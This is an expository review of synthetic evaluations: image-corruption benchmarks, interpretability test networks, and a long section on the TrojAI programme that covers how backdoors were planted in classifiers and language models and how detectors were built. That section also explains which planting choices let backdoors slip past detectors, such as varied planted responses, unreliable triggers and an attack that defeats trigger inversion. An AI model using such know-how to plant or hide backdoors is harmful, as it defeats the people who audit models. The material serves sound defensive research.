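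To find out what makes a selection of corruptions predict natural failures well, they generated thousands of selections and compared each with five natural tests. With six corruptions in total, the average correlation with the natural tests rose from 0.668 when the corruptions came from two categories to 0.716 when they came from all six. Enlarging the selection from one corruption per category to three raised the average further, to 0.748. In selections of twelve corruptions, making the categories very unequal in size reduced the correlation from 0.740 to 0.680.

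The best selections averaged 0.748, compared with 0.702 and 0.650 for two existing tests, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P. The improvement was modest and depended on the target. The new selections were clearly better for ImageNet-R, for sketches and for a set of deliberately difficult photographs, but worse for ImageNetV2. Laugros and colleagues also used the same models and natural tests to support their selection rules and to compare the resulting tests with the old ones. Natural images that played no part in developing the rules would provide a fairer test. Still, the rules are easy to follow. Someone who doesn't know which natural changes to expect has good reason to cover several categories evenly, though a test for snow could work better for someone who expects snow.

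### Why the studies disagree

Classifying photographs can give high correlations, as labelling the pixels of street scenes did. Laugros and colleagues found a correlation of over 0.85 between robustness on ImageNet-C and robustness on ImageNetV2, even though Taori and colleagues found almost none with a similar set of corruptions. The difference in task could still contribute to the gap between 0.24 for ImageNetV2 and 0.759 for street scenes, because none of these studies measured both tasks in the same way.

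The definition of robustness is a more likely cause. Laugros and colleagues measured the drop in accuracy from clean to changed images. More accurate models tend to have smaller drops on both corrupted images and ImageNetV2, so this measure doesn't remove the effect of ordinary accuracy. Laugros and colleagues say their models had similar ordinary accuracy, but the set included both ResNet-18 and a ResNeXt-101 trained on Instagram images, which scored about 70% and 84% on ImageNet in tests by Taori and colleagues.

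Agnihotri and colleagues used raw scores, which depend even more directly on ordinary performance. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), from the same group, found some correlation between segmentation models' ordinary scores and their worst scores under corruption, with exceptions such as DeepLabV3, which did not cope well with corruptions. General quality therefore probably explains part of the 0.759. Researchers could find out how much by calculating effective robustness for the same models, and the only extra data they would need is the models' ordinary Cityscapes scores.

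The choice of models may also affect the correlation. Agnihotri and colleagues compared 26 combinations of network designs, from small to very large, without special robustness training. Taori and colleagues excluded standard models from their correlations and used only models with robustness techniques or additional data. So the street-scene study mainly shows whether better designs do better in both tests, while the ImageNet study shows whether gains from special training carry over from synthetic to natural tests. A small sample makes a correlation less precise, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference between 0.24 and 0.759.

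Similar scenes do not seem to be enough for synthetic corruptions to predict natural failures. ACDC shows streets like those in Cityscapes, but ImageNetV2 also closely resembles ImageNet, and results on it correlated only weakly with results on synthetic corruptions. It may matter more that synthetic snow imitates the real snow in ACDC, whereas nobody knows exactly what makes ImageNetV2 harder. No study here varied scene similarity while keeping everything else the same.

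The clearest evidence comes from comparisons within each study. With the same street-scene models, task and scoring method, the correlation was 0.867 for snow and 0.349 for fog. The kind of corruption therefore appears to matter, even allowing for the uncertainty from having only 26 models. In the ImageNet study, the same average over corruptions had a correlation of 0.61 with robustness on frames from one video collection and −0.01 with robustness on ObjectNet, so the kind of natural change matters as well. ObjectNet varies the viewpoint and background, which blur and noise do not imitate.

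These comparisons do not separate the effects of the task, the choice of models and the similarity of the scenes. But they suggest that a new study should at least report how well ordinary accuracy alone predicts the natural results, to show whether the synthetic test improves the prediction.

### Large vision-language models

Vision-language models take in images and text and answer in words. Many are trained on large web collections that include blurred and compressed pictures. *LAION-C* (2025) therefore argues that most ImageNet-C corruptions are already familiar to current models, so a high score may only mean that a model has seen the same kinds of damage before. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) finds vision-language models fairly robust to many common corruptions, presumably for this reason. *LAION-C* introduces six new distortions, which were difficult even for Gemini and GPT-4o. These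 make the test hard again, but they do not necessarily predict failures in use any better than the old ones.

Corruption can also harm a model in ways that accuracy doesn't measure. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models and found that mild corruption sometimes raised accuracy while making the pattern of probabilities behind the answers worse. Some wrong answers became right, but the right answers were unstable. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites another benchmark, MMRobust-Bench, in which robustness and accuracy were only weakly correlated. A corruption test could therefore measure a property that an ordinary test misses, but that property might not matter in natural conditions.

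In *GRAPE-Bench*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) directly compared how 23 open-weight models performed on 10,841 synthetically corrupted videos of driving and everyday life and on 572 real driving videos, nearly all recorded at night or in rain, snow or fog. Each video came with three multiple-choice questions, such as whether the car stopped for a red light.

Across the 23 video question-answering models, overall accuracy on the corrupted videos predicts accuracy on the real ones no better than accuracy on the clean versions of the same videos does. The Pearson correlations are 0.87 for the corrupted videos and 0.88 for the clean ones. Using only the synthetic driving conditions doesn't help, as it gives a correlation of 0.86. Clean and corrupted accuracy are so closely correlated, at 0.99, that the corrupted videos provide almost no separate information about which model will do best in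 real weather. Taori and colleagues found the same problem with ImageNet models.

Some models ranked differently on synthetic corruptions than on real ones. Gemma 4-31B beat Cosmos-Reason2-32B by 3.4 to 7.0 points in each of the four synthetic driving conditions, but lost by 5.2 to 7.4 points in each of the four real ones. Gemma's clean accuracy was also about a point higher, so the wrong prediction was not specific to the corruptions. The real videos had different scenes and questions, and Cosmos may have been better at those. To show that the simulated weather was at fault, a researcher would need real videos of the same kinds of scene in good weather, with similar questions.

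He and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they used the corrupted videos for training. One pass through about 31,000 synthetic questions raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B on the real videos from 76.7% to 81.1%, with gains in all four conditions. All the training methods they compared used corrupted videos, so some of the gain may have come from practice with the questions or with driving scenes. Training the model on clean versions of the same videos would show how much the corruptions contributed.

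The training experiments also show why it is risky to choose settings by synthetic scores. With large training steps, going from half a pass to two passes raised accuracy on held-out synthetic videos from 85.7% to 87.4% but lowered accuracy on real ones from 77.8% to 75.0%. With much smaller steps, two passes gave 87.3% on synthetic videos and 81.8% on real ones. A developer who looked only at synthetic scores would have slightly preferred a model that was nearly seven points worse on real roads.

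Corrupted images may be more useful for predicting which images a model will get wrong. In *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 44 classifiers, most built from models trained on images with text. They used photographs of ImageNet images shown on a screen or printed on paper, taken under many lighting and camera conditions. They also digitally corrupted the same ImageNet images in 18 ways. Each image therefore has both a physical and a synthetic version, which removes the problem of unmatched scenes.

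For each image that a classifier got right in its original form, Wei and colleagues averaged the probability the classifier assigned to the correct answer across 18 corrupted versions. They treated the images with the lowest averages as the most likely to fail. Under mild physical conditions, checking the riskiest 20% of images found 67% of the failures on screen and 45% of those in print. Ranking by the classifier's confidence on the original image instead found 58% and 36%, and a random 20% would find about 20%. A team that can run only a limited number of physical tests could therefore use the corruptions to decide which images to photograph first.

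The score had to come from the same image to predict well. When Wei and colleagues gave each image the score of another image of the same class, the ROC-AUC under mild conditions fell from about 0.85 to 0.55 on screen and from 0.80 to 0.58 in print.

Predicting the accuracy of whole models was less successful. Wei and colleagues started with a baseline prediction based partly on each model's accuracy on clean and corrupted images. Adding statistics about how the model's answers and confidence changed from image to image reduced the average error from 3.35 to 2.25 points for mild print conditions, but slightly increased it for mild screen conditions. The ranking of individual images also failed when the physical changes were severe enough. Its ROC-AUC was 0.512 in the most extreme print conditions, hardly better than guessing.

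## Varying how backdoors are planted before trusting a detector

Researchers can check corrupted photographs against real ones because real photographs are plentiful. They have no comparable collection of models that real attackers have tampered with, so they test backdoor detectors on models in which they planted the backdoors themselves. The nearest substitute for a real test is to plant backdoors using several methods and check whether a detector that works on one method also works on the others.

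IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, did this on a large scale in its TrojAI programme. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes 19,264 models that evaluators trained for the tests, about half of them with backdoors.

### How TrojAI built and hid its models

TrojAI was meant for organisations that must decide whether to trust a finished model from someone else without seeing its training data. The programme ran in rounds, each with its own kind of model and rules for planting backdoors. It began with image classifiers in 2020 and later added object detectors, text models, malware detectors, game-playing agents and large language models.

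In the early image rounds, evaluators pasted traffic signs onto street photographs. To plant a backdoor, they added a small coloured polygon to some of the training images and changed those images' labels. The trained model then classified signs correctly unless the polygon was present. Other triggers were colour filters over the whole picture, which the programme called Instagram triggers. Some triggers worked only on one kind of sign, in one position or in one colour. To teach a model this condition, the evaluators also showed it the polygon on other signs with the correct labels.

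A clean model can look like a backdoored one if it often confuses two signs or if small adversarial perturbations easily fool it. The evaluators therefore required high accuracy and tried to make the models resistant to such perturbations.

They divided the models in most rounds into three sets. They published the training set with its labels and kept the test and holdout sets on a server at NIST, the US standards institute. Teams submitted their detectors as sealed software packages, which the server ran without internet access, so no team could inspect the test models by hand. A team could still tune its detector to the test set by submitting many versions and watching the scores, which the holdout set was meant to reveal.

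However, all three sets in a round came from the same recipe. Hiding the test models prevents teams from memorising them, but a detector can still rely on something that every model in the round shares.

### Weight analysis

Detectors based on weight analysis never run the suspect model. They look for traces of the backdoor in its weights:

1. The developer collects many models that are known to be clean or backdoored.
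2. A program summarises each model's weights, for example by their average, spread and extreme values in each layer.
3. The developer trains an ordinary classifier to tell the two groups apart from these summaries.
4. The classifier scores the suspect model.

If a backdoor's trigger makes a model assign any image to one class, the model has to map a much wider range of internal features to that class than to the others. The backdoor therefore tends to leave a trace in the final layer, where the weights leading to that class have an unusually large sum.

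Weight analysis is fast and can be very accurate. One version had a ROC-AUC of 0.99 in two malware rounds, though only 0.72 in a third. The main weakness of weight analysis is that it needs labelled models similar to the suspect one. Early image rounds came with about 1,000 such models, but a buyer who receives one model from an unknown attacker may have none.

The way the test models were trained can affect which version of the method works better. The order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary, so two networks trained from different random starting weights may do the same thing with their neurons in a different order, and comparing their weights position by position makes little sense. One team sorted the weights first to address this. On digit classifiers trained from random weights, sorting raised the ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87. On question-answering models that started from pre-trained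 ones, it lowered the ROC-AUC from 0.97 to 0.81, probably because their neurons already lined up and sorting discarded useful information about position.

TrojAI trained models from scratch when feasible, which made weight analysis harder. But an attacker could also download a public model, add a backdoor by further training, and upload it under a similar name. A test for that threat should include models made that way.

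### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion runs the model and tries to reconstruct the trigger. For an image classifier, a typical search works like this:

1. The program picks a class that an attacker might have chosen as the target and takes clean images of other classes.
2. It adds the same patch to every image and adjusts the patch's pixels step by step, as in an adversarial attack, to raise the probability of the target class, with a penalty for large patches.
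3. It flags the model if a suspiciously small patch changes the classification of most images.

Finding a trigger patch provides direct evidence of a backdoor, since anyone can apply the patch and watch the model fail. But the search can be very slow. In one TrojAI object detection round, existing methods would have taken about 50 hours per model, and the limit was 10 minutes. A detector called ODSCAN cut this to a few hundred seconds, partly by abandoning unpromising candidates early. It also searched only for polygons, the shape TrojAI's evaluators used for their patches. This restriction was sensible for winning the round, but it makes the score weaker evidence of how well ODSCAN would work against attackers who use other kinds of trigger.

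A change in how the test models were made affected the two detectors very differently. In the August 2022 object detection round, all the models came from one data set and two architectures (network designs). A simple form of weight analysis scored a ROC-AUC of 0.96, and ODSCAN scored 0.951. The February 2023 round used several data sets and more architectures. ODSCAN still scored 0.926, but the weight analysis fell to 0.52, hardly better than guessing. The rounds also differed in other ways, and another form of weight analysis reached 0.75 in the second round. Still, someone who had seen only the first round would have judged the two detectors equally good and might have chosen the faster one.

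Inversion can also miss backdoors. One TrojAI team designed an attack that changes how a model's output varies near the trigger. Reese and colleagues report that this attack defeated inversion searches without making the backdoor less effective.

### Running detectors on other rounds' models

The evaluators tested whether the detectors' performance depended on the recipe. They took the detectors that teams had submitted for the second, third and fourth image classification rounds, held between August 2020 and February 2021, and ran each one on the models from all three rounds.

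The detectors were scored by *cross-entropy*. For each model, the detector outputs a probability that the model has a backdoor, and its loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the correct answer. Always answering 50% gives an average loss of 0.69, and a detector had to get below about 0.35 to beat a round. Confident mistakes are penalized heavily, so giving the correct answer a probability of 1% results in a loss of 4.6.

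The table summarises the evaluators' descriptions of the three strongest teams' results.

| Team | Detector built for | Round 2 models | Round 3 models | Round 4 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspecta–Purdue–Rutgers | Round 2 | Good | Weak | Poor |
| Perspecta–Purdue–Rutgers | Round 3 | Good | Good | Poor |
| Perspecta–Purdue–Rutgers | Round 4 | Good | Fair | Good |
| SRI | Round 2 | Good | Weak | Weak |
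| SRI | Round 3 | Weak | Fairly good | Weak |
| SRI | Round 4 | Poor | Poor | Good |
| ARM–UCSD | Round 3 | Poor | Good | Poor |

Most of these detectors did well only on the round they were built for, but the first team's detectors worked on more rounds each time. Reese and colleagues rightly count this as a success of the programme, because it shows that a single detector can handle several recipes.

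But the team could study the public models from earlier rounds while building its later detectors. A buyer may face an attacker who uses a recipe that no developer has seen. Every detector in the table that faced a later round did weakly or poorly on it. The results are therefore good evidence that developers can build detectors that cover known recipes, but they include no success on a new one.

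In the fourth round, detectors often did better on the public training models than on the hidden ones, a sign of some memorising. But they scored similarly on the hidden test and holdout sets, so a team could pass both and still fail on another round.

Cross-entropy may overstate the failures, because it also rises when a detector's probabilities shift but its ranking of the models stays correct. The evaluators did not report ROC-AUC for this experiment, so it is unclear how often correcting the probabilities would have fixed the failures.

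One later detector did transfer to new conditions without adjustment. It checked agents that had to cross a grid without stepping into lava. A clean agent's choices respond strongly to lava in front of it, but a backdoored agent's choices respond differently, even when no trigger is present. The detector used this difference and had a ROC-AUC of 0.99 in the first lava round and 0.98 in the next, which used new, randomised environments. It probably transferred because it relied on the backdoor's effect on the agent, which stayed much the same, and not on the trigger or the layout.

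### Which models the detectors got wrong

The evaluators had recorded how they made every model, so they could check which choices affected detection. For each round, they compared the accuracy of the better detectors on models with different settings, counting a detector as correct if its probability was on the right side of 50%. In the September 2022 image round, some teams' accuracy depended heavily on the architecture:

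| Team | MobileNet v2 | ResNet-50 | Vision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspecta–IUB | 67% | 95% | 77% |
| ICSI | 77% | 88% | 83% |
| SRI | 84% | 83% | 76% |

The three teams rank in exactly the opposite order on MobileNet as on ResNet-50, yet with equal numbers of each architecture, their average accuracies would be within three percentage points of each other. These three teams varied the most, and architecture mattered little for the six qualifying teams as a whole. SRI's figures come from only two detectors and have a margin of error of 5 to 7 points.

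The kind of trigger mattered more. Accuracy on backdoored models dropped by more than 20% when none of a model's triggers was a colour filter. Filters were easier to detect than patches, although the evaluators had considered them a challenge because many detection methods assume that a trigger is a small patch. Detectors were also less accurate on models with fewer than 15 classes (76%, compared with 87% for the rest).

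A detector's high average accuracy can hide poor accuracy on one kind of backdoor, and an attacker who knew this would use that kind. In a January 2022 round for text models, the better detectors were right about 84% of the time overall but caught only 32% of the models with one type of phrase trigger.

Some findings reversed between rounds. In the February 2021 image round, backdoored models with lower accuracy were harder to classify correctly, but in September 2022, models with higher accuracy were harder. The two object detection rounds also gave opposite results, although one comparison used accuracy on validation data and the other used accuracy on test data. A tester therefore cannot assume that accurate models are easier or harder to classify.

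The analysis cannot explain the reversal, because the detectors, architectures and balance of the data all changed between the rounds. The evaluators also did not set the models' accuracy, which resulted from training, so it may be a proxy for another property. They tried to remove one of these differences by running the older detectors on the newer models, but a software library upgrade had made them incompatible. Archiving the complete software environment along with the detector would help avoid this problem when repeating a test.

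Reese and colleagues also analysed far too few models to separate all the possible causes. They estimate that the settings in the February 2021 round allowed about 900 million different models, and they analysed about 300. To test whether a setting matters, a tester can train pairs of models that differ only in that setting, as in the matched circuit experiments on quantum processors.

### Combining detectors from several teams

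If detectors fail on different models, combining them should help. The evaluators tested this by training a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on individual detectors' probabilities. For the third image round, a forest using 17 detectors from three teams had a cross-entropy of 0.148 on models it had not trained on. A forest using five of those detectors, chosen to include all three teams, did almost as well, at 0.149.

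Using detectors from only one team increased the loss by 0.08 to 0.23, depending on the team. The mixture also did better in a smaller experiment with two teams in a text round. This is a good reason to fund several approaches. But the forests were trained and tested on models from the same round, so the results do not show whether a combination also works better on a new recipe.

### Flaws that nobody planted

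A clean model can have a weakness that looks just like a backdoor. If nearly all the cows in its training images stand on grass, it may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and someone could exploit this by adding grass to a picture of another animal. TrojAI called such weaknesses *natural trojans*. Trigger inversion may find one and flag the model, which counts as a false positive because nobody planted the weakness.

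A method called Ex-Ray tries to filter out these alarms. It finds the neurons that account for the normal difference between two classes and the neurons that the suspected trigger affects. If the two sets largely overlap, the trigger probably just imitates the other class, and Ex-Ray treats it as natural. Adding this check improved the accuracy of one existing detector by 17 to 41%.

To see how common the problem was, the evaluators looked for clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors had misclassified. In most rounds, these made up 4 to 14% of the clean models. They tended to have had stronger adversarial training than other clean models, even though the evaluators had used adversarial training partly to make backdoors easier to distinguish from ordinary weaknesses.

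The evaluators did not establish that these models had natural trojans. In a March 2021 text round, half of the suspicious models were trained on one of eleven data sets, a collection of grocery reviews. Models trained on those reviews may have had exploitable weaknesses, or the detectors may have been unreliable on them for some other reason.

That round also had the largest number of suspicious models, 36 out of 252. Reese and colleagues mention that some of its supposedly clean models were poisoned, so some of the alarms may have been correct. Building a test case gives reliable ground truth only if the building process worked. When many detectors agree on a "wrong" answer, the label is worth checking.

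False positives also matter much more in use than in these tests, because about half of TrojAI's models had backdoors. Suppose a detector catches 90% of backdoored models and flags 5% of clean ones. Among 1,000 models, half of them backdoored, it raises 450 correct alarms and 25 false ones. If only 10 of the 1,000 have backdoors, the same detector, with the same ROC-AUC, raises 9 correct alarms and about 50 false ones, so about 15% of its alarms are correct.

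Whether a natural trojan should count as a false alarm depends on the user. Someone investigating sabotage wants to exclude it, but someone about to deploy the model may need to fix it whatever its origin. A test report can serve both if it counts natural trojans separately, which requires checking whether the trigger the detector found works.

### Perfect scores on language models

TrojAI's two language-model detection rounds show how much a detector's score can depend on one choice in how a backdoor is planted. In the April 2024 round, the evaluators trained models to respond to a fixed phrase with another fixed piece of text. This left an obvious trace, because a model trained many times on the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer" would complete it when given only the word "mercury".

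The detector BAIT used a similar trace in the response. It tries each item in the model's vocabulary as the possible first word of a hidden response, and checks whether the words that follow become unusually likely across many ordinary prompts. BAIT had a perfect ROC-AUC of 1.00 on the round, and got the same score on a revised version without any tuning.

For the October 2024 round, the evaluators still used fixed triggers but changed what the triggers made the model do. For example, a model would answer the user's question correctly and then advertise a related fictional product, with new wording each time, so there was no longer a fixed response to find. Every detector submitted had a ROC-AUC below 0.6. One would expect this result if the detectors relied on memorised text, but the models also differed in other ways, so the experiment does not isolate the cause.

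The April round had also excluded any model with a backdoor that worked less than 95% of the time. An attacker who can try a trigger repeatedly does not need it to be that reliable. The evaluators later tested the best detectors on 12 models whose backdoors worked less often. Some of the four detectors with perfect scores on the original models did much worse on these, and the worst result was close to guessing. But in an earlier question-answering round, the median drop in detectors' ROC-AUC on weaker backdoors was less than 0.05. Weak backdoors are therefore sometimes harder to detect, but not always, and evaluators have to include them in tests to find out when they are.

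### Where the planted response appears

The evaluators used the same kind of language model to study *linear probes*, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input. Unlike the detectors above, these probes detect whether a particular prompt has activated a backdoor. The researcher must already know the trigger to train them.

The evaluators took 40 models, some with several backdoors, and trained probes for each backdoor as follows:

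1. They prepared prompts that ended with the trigger and similar prompts without it.
2. They ran the prompts through the model and recorded the activations at the last position of each prompt, after every layer.
3. They labelled a prompt as active if it contained the trigger and the planted response appeared within the next 50 tokens (words or parts of words).
4. They averaged the activations for the active prompts and for the others, and used the difference between the averages as the probe.
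5. They scored new prompts by how strongly their activations pointed in that direction.

A probe could succeed just by recognising the last word of the trigger, so the evaluators also ran a version in which the clean prompts ended with that word. Before the first layer, where the activations represent only the word itself, the probes could then do no better than guess. Within about four layers, most had reached nearly their full accuracy, so by then the activations carried information about the whole trigger.

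For each backdoor, the evaluators took the highest ROC-AUC of any layer. These scores averaged 0.935 across all the backdoors, but the average was 0.998 for models trained with the response always immediately after the trigger and 0.865 for models trained with the response anywhere after it. A likely reason is that only a model that must respond immediately has to represent the response at the position the probe reads.

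Some of the gap may come from the labels. If a model in the second group produced the response after more than 50 tokens, the prompt counted as inactive even though the trigger had worked.

This choice about placement mattered more than any other setting. Its correlation with the probes' ROC-AUC was 0.94, compared with 0.15 or less for the learning rate, the number of passes through the training data and the share of poisoned data. Attack success rate, meaning how often the trigger works, had an overall correlation of 0.82, but only 0.48 within the group with immediate responses and −0.20 within the other group. Most of the overall correlation therefore probably arose because placement affected both the attack success rate and how easy the backdoor was to detect.

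Someone reading only "ROC-AUC 0.998 on planted backdoors" would have no reason to ask where the response appeared in the training text, a choice a developer might make in one line of code and leave out of the paper. Other white-box methods might also give different results on the same models. For example, a TrojAI experiment with sparse autoencoders found no clear sign of a backdoor.

### Varying the effect as well as the trigger

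*ConfGuard* (2025) introduces a detector that relies on a model being unusually confident when it produces a planted response. The detector worked on all three planted responses tested. Models also tend to be more confident on text they have trained on, so *ConfGuard* tests the detector on 2,000 ordinary training examples as well, where it consistently raised few false alarms. This is a well-chosen control, but all three planted responses were specific sentences, so the test does not cover changes of behaviour such as TrojAI's improvised advertisements.

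*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) tested BEAT, a detector for backdoors that make a model stop refusing harmful requests, on six models whose backdoors had a different effect. The trigger changed the answer to a classification task but did not affect refusals. BEAT failed to detect these backdoors because it relies on changes in refusal behaviour. Its developers could have predicted this failure from how the method works, but they would not have found it by testing only on backdoors that affect refusals.

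## Using test models whose inner workings are known

Someone who plants a backdoor in a network knows the trigger and the response, but not how the weights connect them. Interpretability methods are meant to explain such mechanisms, but we can't check their explanations of a trained network against a known answer, because training produced the weights and nobody wrote down the algorithm they carry out.

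Researchers usually check an explanation by intervening on the model. If they propose a *circuit*, a set of components that together perform a task, changing activations inside it should change the output in the predicted way, and changing activations elsewhere should not affect the output. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *INTERPBENCH* that there are several competing versions of this check and that different ways of disabling a component give different results. To learn which version to trust, researchers would have to test each one on proposed circuits they already know to be correct or incorrect.

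Circuits worked out by hand can be incomplete or wrong even after careful analysis, so they are a poor substitute for models whose workings are known. In *Tracr*, Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) compare developing interpretability methods without such models to inventing a microscope lens without ever being able to point it at a familiar shape. They therefore built networks that run a known program.

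### Compiling a program into a network

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each symbol in its input. Attention layers move information between positions, and MLP layers work on each position separately. Every layer reads from these lists and adds its results to them.

Tracr translates a short program into the weights of a transformer. One example program calculates, at each position, what fraction of the symbols so far were "x". For the input "xacx", the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. Tracr compiles it roughly as follows:

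1. It breaks the program into two operations. The first marks each symbol 1 if it is an "x" and 0 otherwise, and the second averages these marks over all positions so far.
2. It works out which values each operation can produce.
3. It turns the first operation into an MLP, because it looks at one position at a time, and the second into an attention head, because it combines positions.
4. It arranges these pieces in layers, adding layers that do nothing where the transformer's fixed order requires them.
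5. It gives each variable its own part of the list of numbers, which no other variable may use, and fills in the weights.

The finished network has 14 numbers per position: 12 for the input, one for the mark and one for the fraction. If an interpretability tool reports that the MLP calculates the fraction, the researcher knows that the tool is wrong.

However, ordinary training would not produce such a network. Most of its weights and activations are zero, and it has no *superposition*, which is when a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. A simple tool that reported every component with nonzero weights might do well on Tracr networks but be useless on trained ones.

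Lindner and colleagues tried to make the networks more natural by training a projection that squeezes the list of numbers into fewer dimensions. The "x" program still worked with 6 dimensions instead of 14. A compressed sorting program was also nearly perfectly accurate, but its layers' outputs no longer matched the original's (their average cosine similarity was about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction). It seemed to store each item's target position as a single number, whereas the compiled version used a separate slot for each possible position. The original program therefore no longer exactly described how the more realistic network worked. Lindner and colleagues recommend treating a test on compiled models as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation".

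### Training a network to follow a known circuit

Gupta and colleagues take a different route to realism. They start with an ordinary untrained network and train it to follow a given circuit. Their method relies on *interchange interventions*, in which the researcher runs a network on one input but replaces the activations of one component with those from a second input. If the component holds the "is this an x?" mark, the output should change just as the program's output would if the mark came from the second input. Training works like this:

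1. The researcher assigns each step of the program to a component of the new network, such as an attention head.
2. The training procedure makes the same swap in the program and in the network, and adjusts the weights so that their outputs agree.
3. It also swaps the activations of components that have no assigned step, and penalises any change in the output.
4. It trains the network to give the right answers without any swaps.

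Step 3 is new, and makes the training *strict*. To see why it is needed, suppose a network should calculate 3x + 2. The assigned component does this correctly, but two others add x and −x to the output. These cancel, so the network always gives the right answer, and every swap of the assigned component has the right effect. But swapping either of the other two alone would change the output, even though neither is part of the supposed circuit. In tests on 16 tasks, networks trained without step 3 often had components outside the circuit that strongly affected the output. With step 3, these effects were small.

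Even with strict training, the answer key may be partly wrong. A component that adds the same constant for every input will pass all the swaps, but setting it to zero may change the output. Gupta and colleagues found that zeroing components outside the circuit did affect the output. They acknowledge that the circuits may therefore not be entirely correct, though many researchers consider zeroing an unreliable test.

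InterpBench, the resulting collection, contains 86 networks, 85 of which implement Tracr programs. The other implements a simplified version of a circuit that researchers had found in the language model GPT-2. That circuit completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

Gupta and colleagues tested realism in two ways. First, they compared the weights of one layer in three networks for the "x" task. The strictly trained network's weights were distributed much more like an ordinarily trained network's than Tracr's were. Second, they ran a circuit-discovery method on all three kinds of network for 11 tasks, disabled the parts it rejected, and measured the remaining accuracy at different settings. The strictly trained networks' accuracy followed the ordinary networks' more closely than Tracr's did. The second test is more informative because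 it measures whether a method behaves similarly on test networks and ordinary ones. But the ordinary networks were also tiny and performed one task each, so neither test shows that InterpBench resembles a language model.

The collection was then used to compare five circuit-discovery methods by how well they separated true connections from false ones.

| Method | How it chooses | Result on 16 networks |
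|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Intervenes on connections and keeps those that matter | Best, jointly with the next |
| Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients | Estimates each connection's effect from gradients at several points | Not distinguishable from ACDC |
| Subnetwork probing on connections | Learns which connections to keep | Close third |
| Subnetwork probing on components | Learns which whole components to keep | Clearly worse than ACDC |
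| Edge attribution patching | Estimates each connection's effect from a single gradient | Poor |

An earlier comparison, which relied mostly on circuits found by hand, did not clearly show whether ACDC or subnetwork probing performed better. On InterpBench, a randomly chosen ACDC score was higher than a randomly chosen subnetwork probing score about 74% of the time, and the difference was unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.0004).

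Part of this ranking may come from how the test networks were trained. Gupta and colleagues found that the gradients in their networks, which measure how much the output responds to a tiny change, were very small, possibly because training continued until every swap gave the right result. This could explain why subnetwork probing and plain attribution patching, which both depend on gradients, did badly. It cannot be the full explanation, because the version of attribution patching with integrated gradients did well and researchers had already criticised the plain version for other reasons.

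### Sparse autoencoders and 16,384 known features

Finding a circuit is easier if one knows what the network's activations represent. *Sparse autoencoders* (SAEs), a popular tool for this, are based on the assumption that each activation vector is a sum of a few *features*, which are directions that represent concepts. An SAE's encoder turns the activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, called *latents*, most of which are zero. Its decoder rebuilds the vector by adding up one direction for each nonzero latent. The SAE is trained to rebuild the vector accurately with few nonzero latents, in the hope that each latent will match one feature.

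Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so it is hard to say whether this hope comes true. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, therefore generate activations from features they chose themselves. Their standard model has 16,384 features, each a nearly random direction in 768 dimensions. Each activation vector is

a = Σᵢ cᵢdᵢ + b

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i, cᵢ is its strength (zero if the feature is inactive) and b is a constant. On average, 34 features are active at once.

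The model also has structure that researchers expect in language. A few features are common, most are rare, and some tend to occur together. The model arranges 10,880 of the features in trees, where a feature such as "golden retriever" can be active only if its parent "dog" is, and never at the same time as another breed. The SAEs in the test have fewer latents (4,096) than the model has features, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect the same of SAEs on language models.

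With the true features known, they could measure how well an SAE rebuilds the activations and, separately, how well its latents match the features. Several patterns from language models reappeared:

- Matryoshka SAEs, which must also rebuild the activations using only their first few latents, matched the features best but rebuilt the activations poorly.
- Matching Pursuit SAEs did the reverse.
- Two leading designs, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, performed almost equally well.
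- Allowing more active latents made an SAE miss fewer features but raise more false alarms.
- SAEs were worse at detecting features than simple classifiers trained with the correct labels.

On the last point, the best SAE had an F1 score of about 0.88, while the classifiers averaged 0.974. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of a feature's appearances that are detected. The comparison somewhat favours the classifiers, because each had its own tuned detection threshold, whereas a latent counted as active whenever it was above zero.

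The test also exposed a failure that would have been hard to find in a language model. A Matching Pursuit SAE picks the latent that best matches the activation vector, subtracts its contribution, and repeats this on what is left. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 1,536 down to 256. Fewer dimensions force the features to overlap more, and as expected, the other SAEs rebuilt the activations less well. The Matching Pursuit SAEs rebuilt them better, even though their latents matched the true features less well. They were apparently using accidental overlaps to rebuild the vectors from the wrong features, so measuring reconstruction alone would have suggested that they had improved.

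### Can a method fail the test and still work?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark, SynthSAEBench, as a lower-bound test. SAEs rely on the assumption that features are directions, which is true by construction in the synthetic model. They argue that a method that fails there is unlikely to work on real language models, where the assumption may be only partly true. A failure on SynthSAEBench also can't be blamed on features not being simple directions, which is a possible explanation when SAEs perform poorly on language models. Gupta and colleagues similarly claim that methods which cannot find the right circuits in InterpBench's small networks will not give faithful results on the most advanced language models.

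A method's failure on a synthetic case implies that it will fail on a real one only if the synthetic case is at least as easy in every way that matters to the method. A synthetic case can satisfy the method's main assumption and still be harder in other ways. For example, CDCL SAT solvers can fail on artificial formulas with clear community structure yet solve enormous industrial formulas.

SynthSAEBench could be harder than a language model in at least two ways, one of which is how much its features overlap. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the benchmark's features overlap about as much as a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, and more than trillions would in a modern large one. If features in large models overlap less than this, Matching Pursuit SAEs may have less to exploit there.

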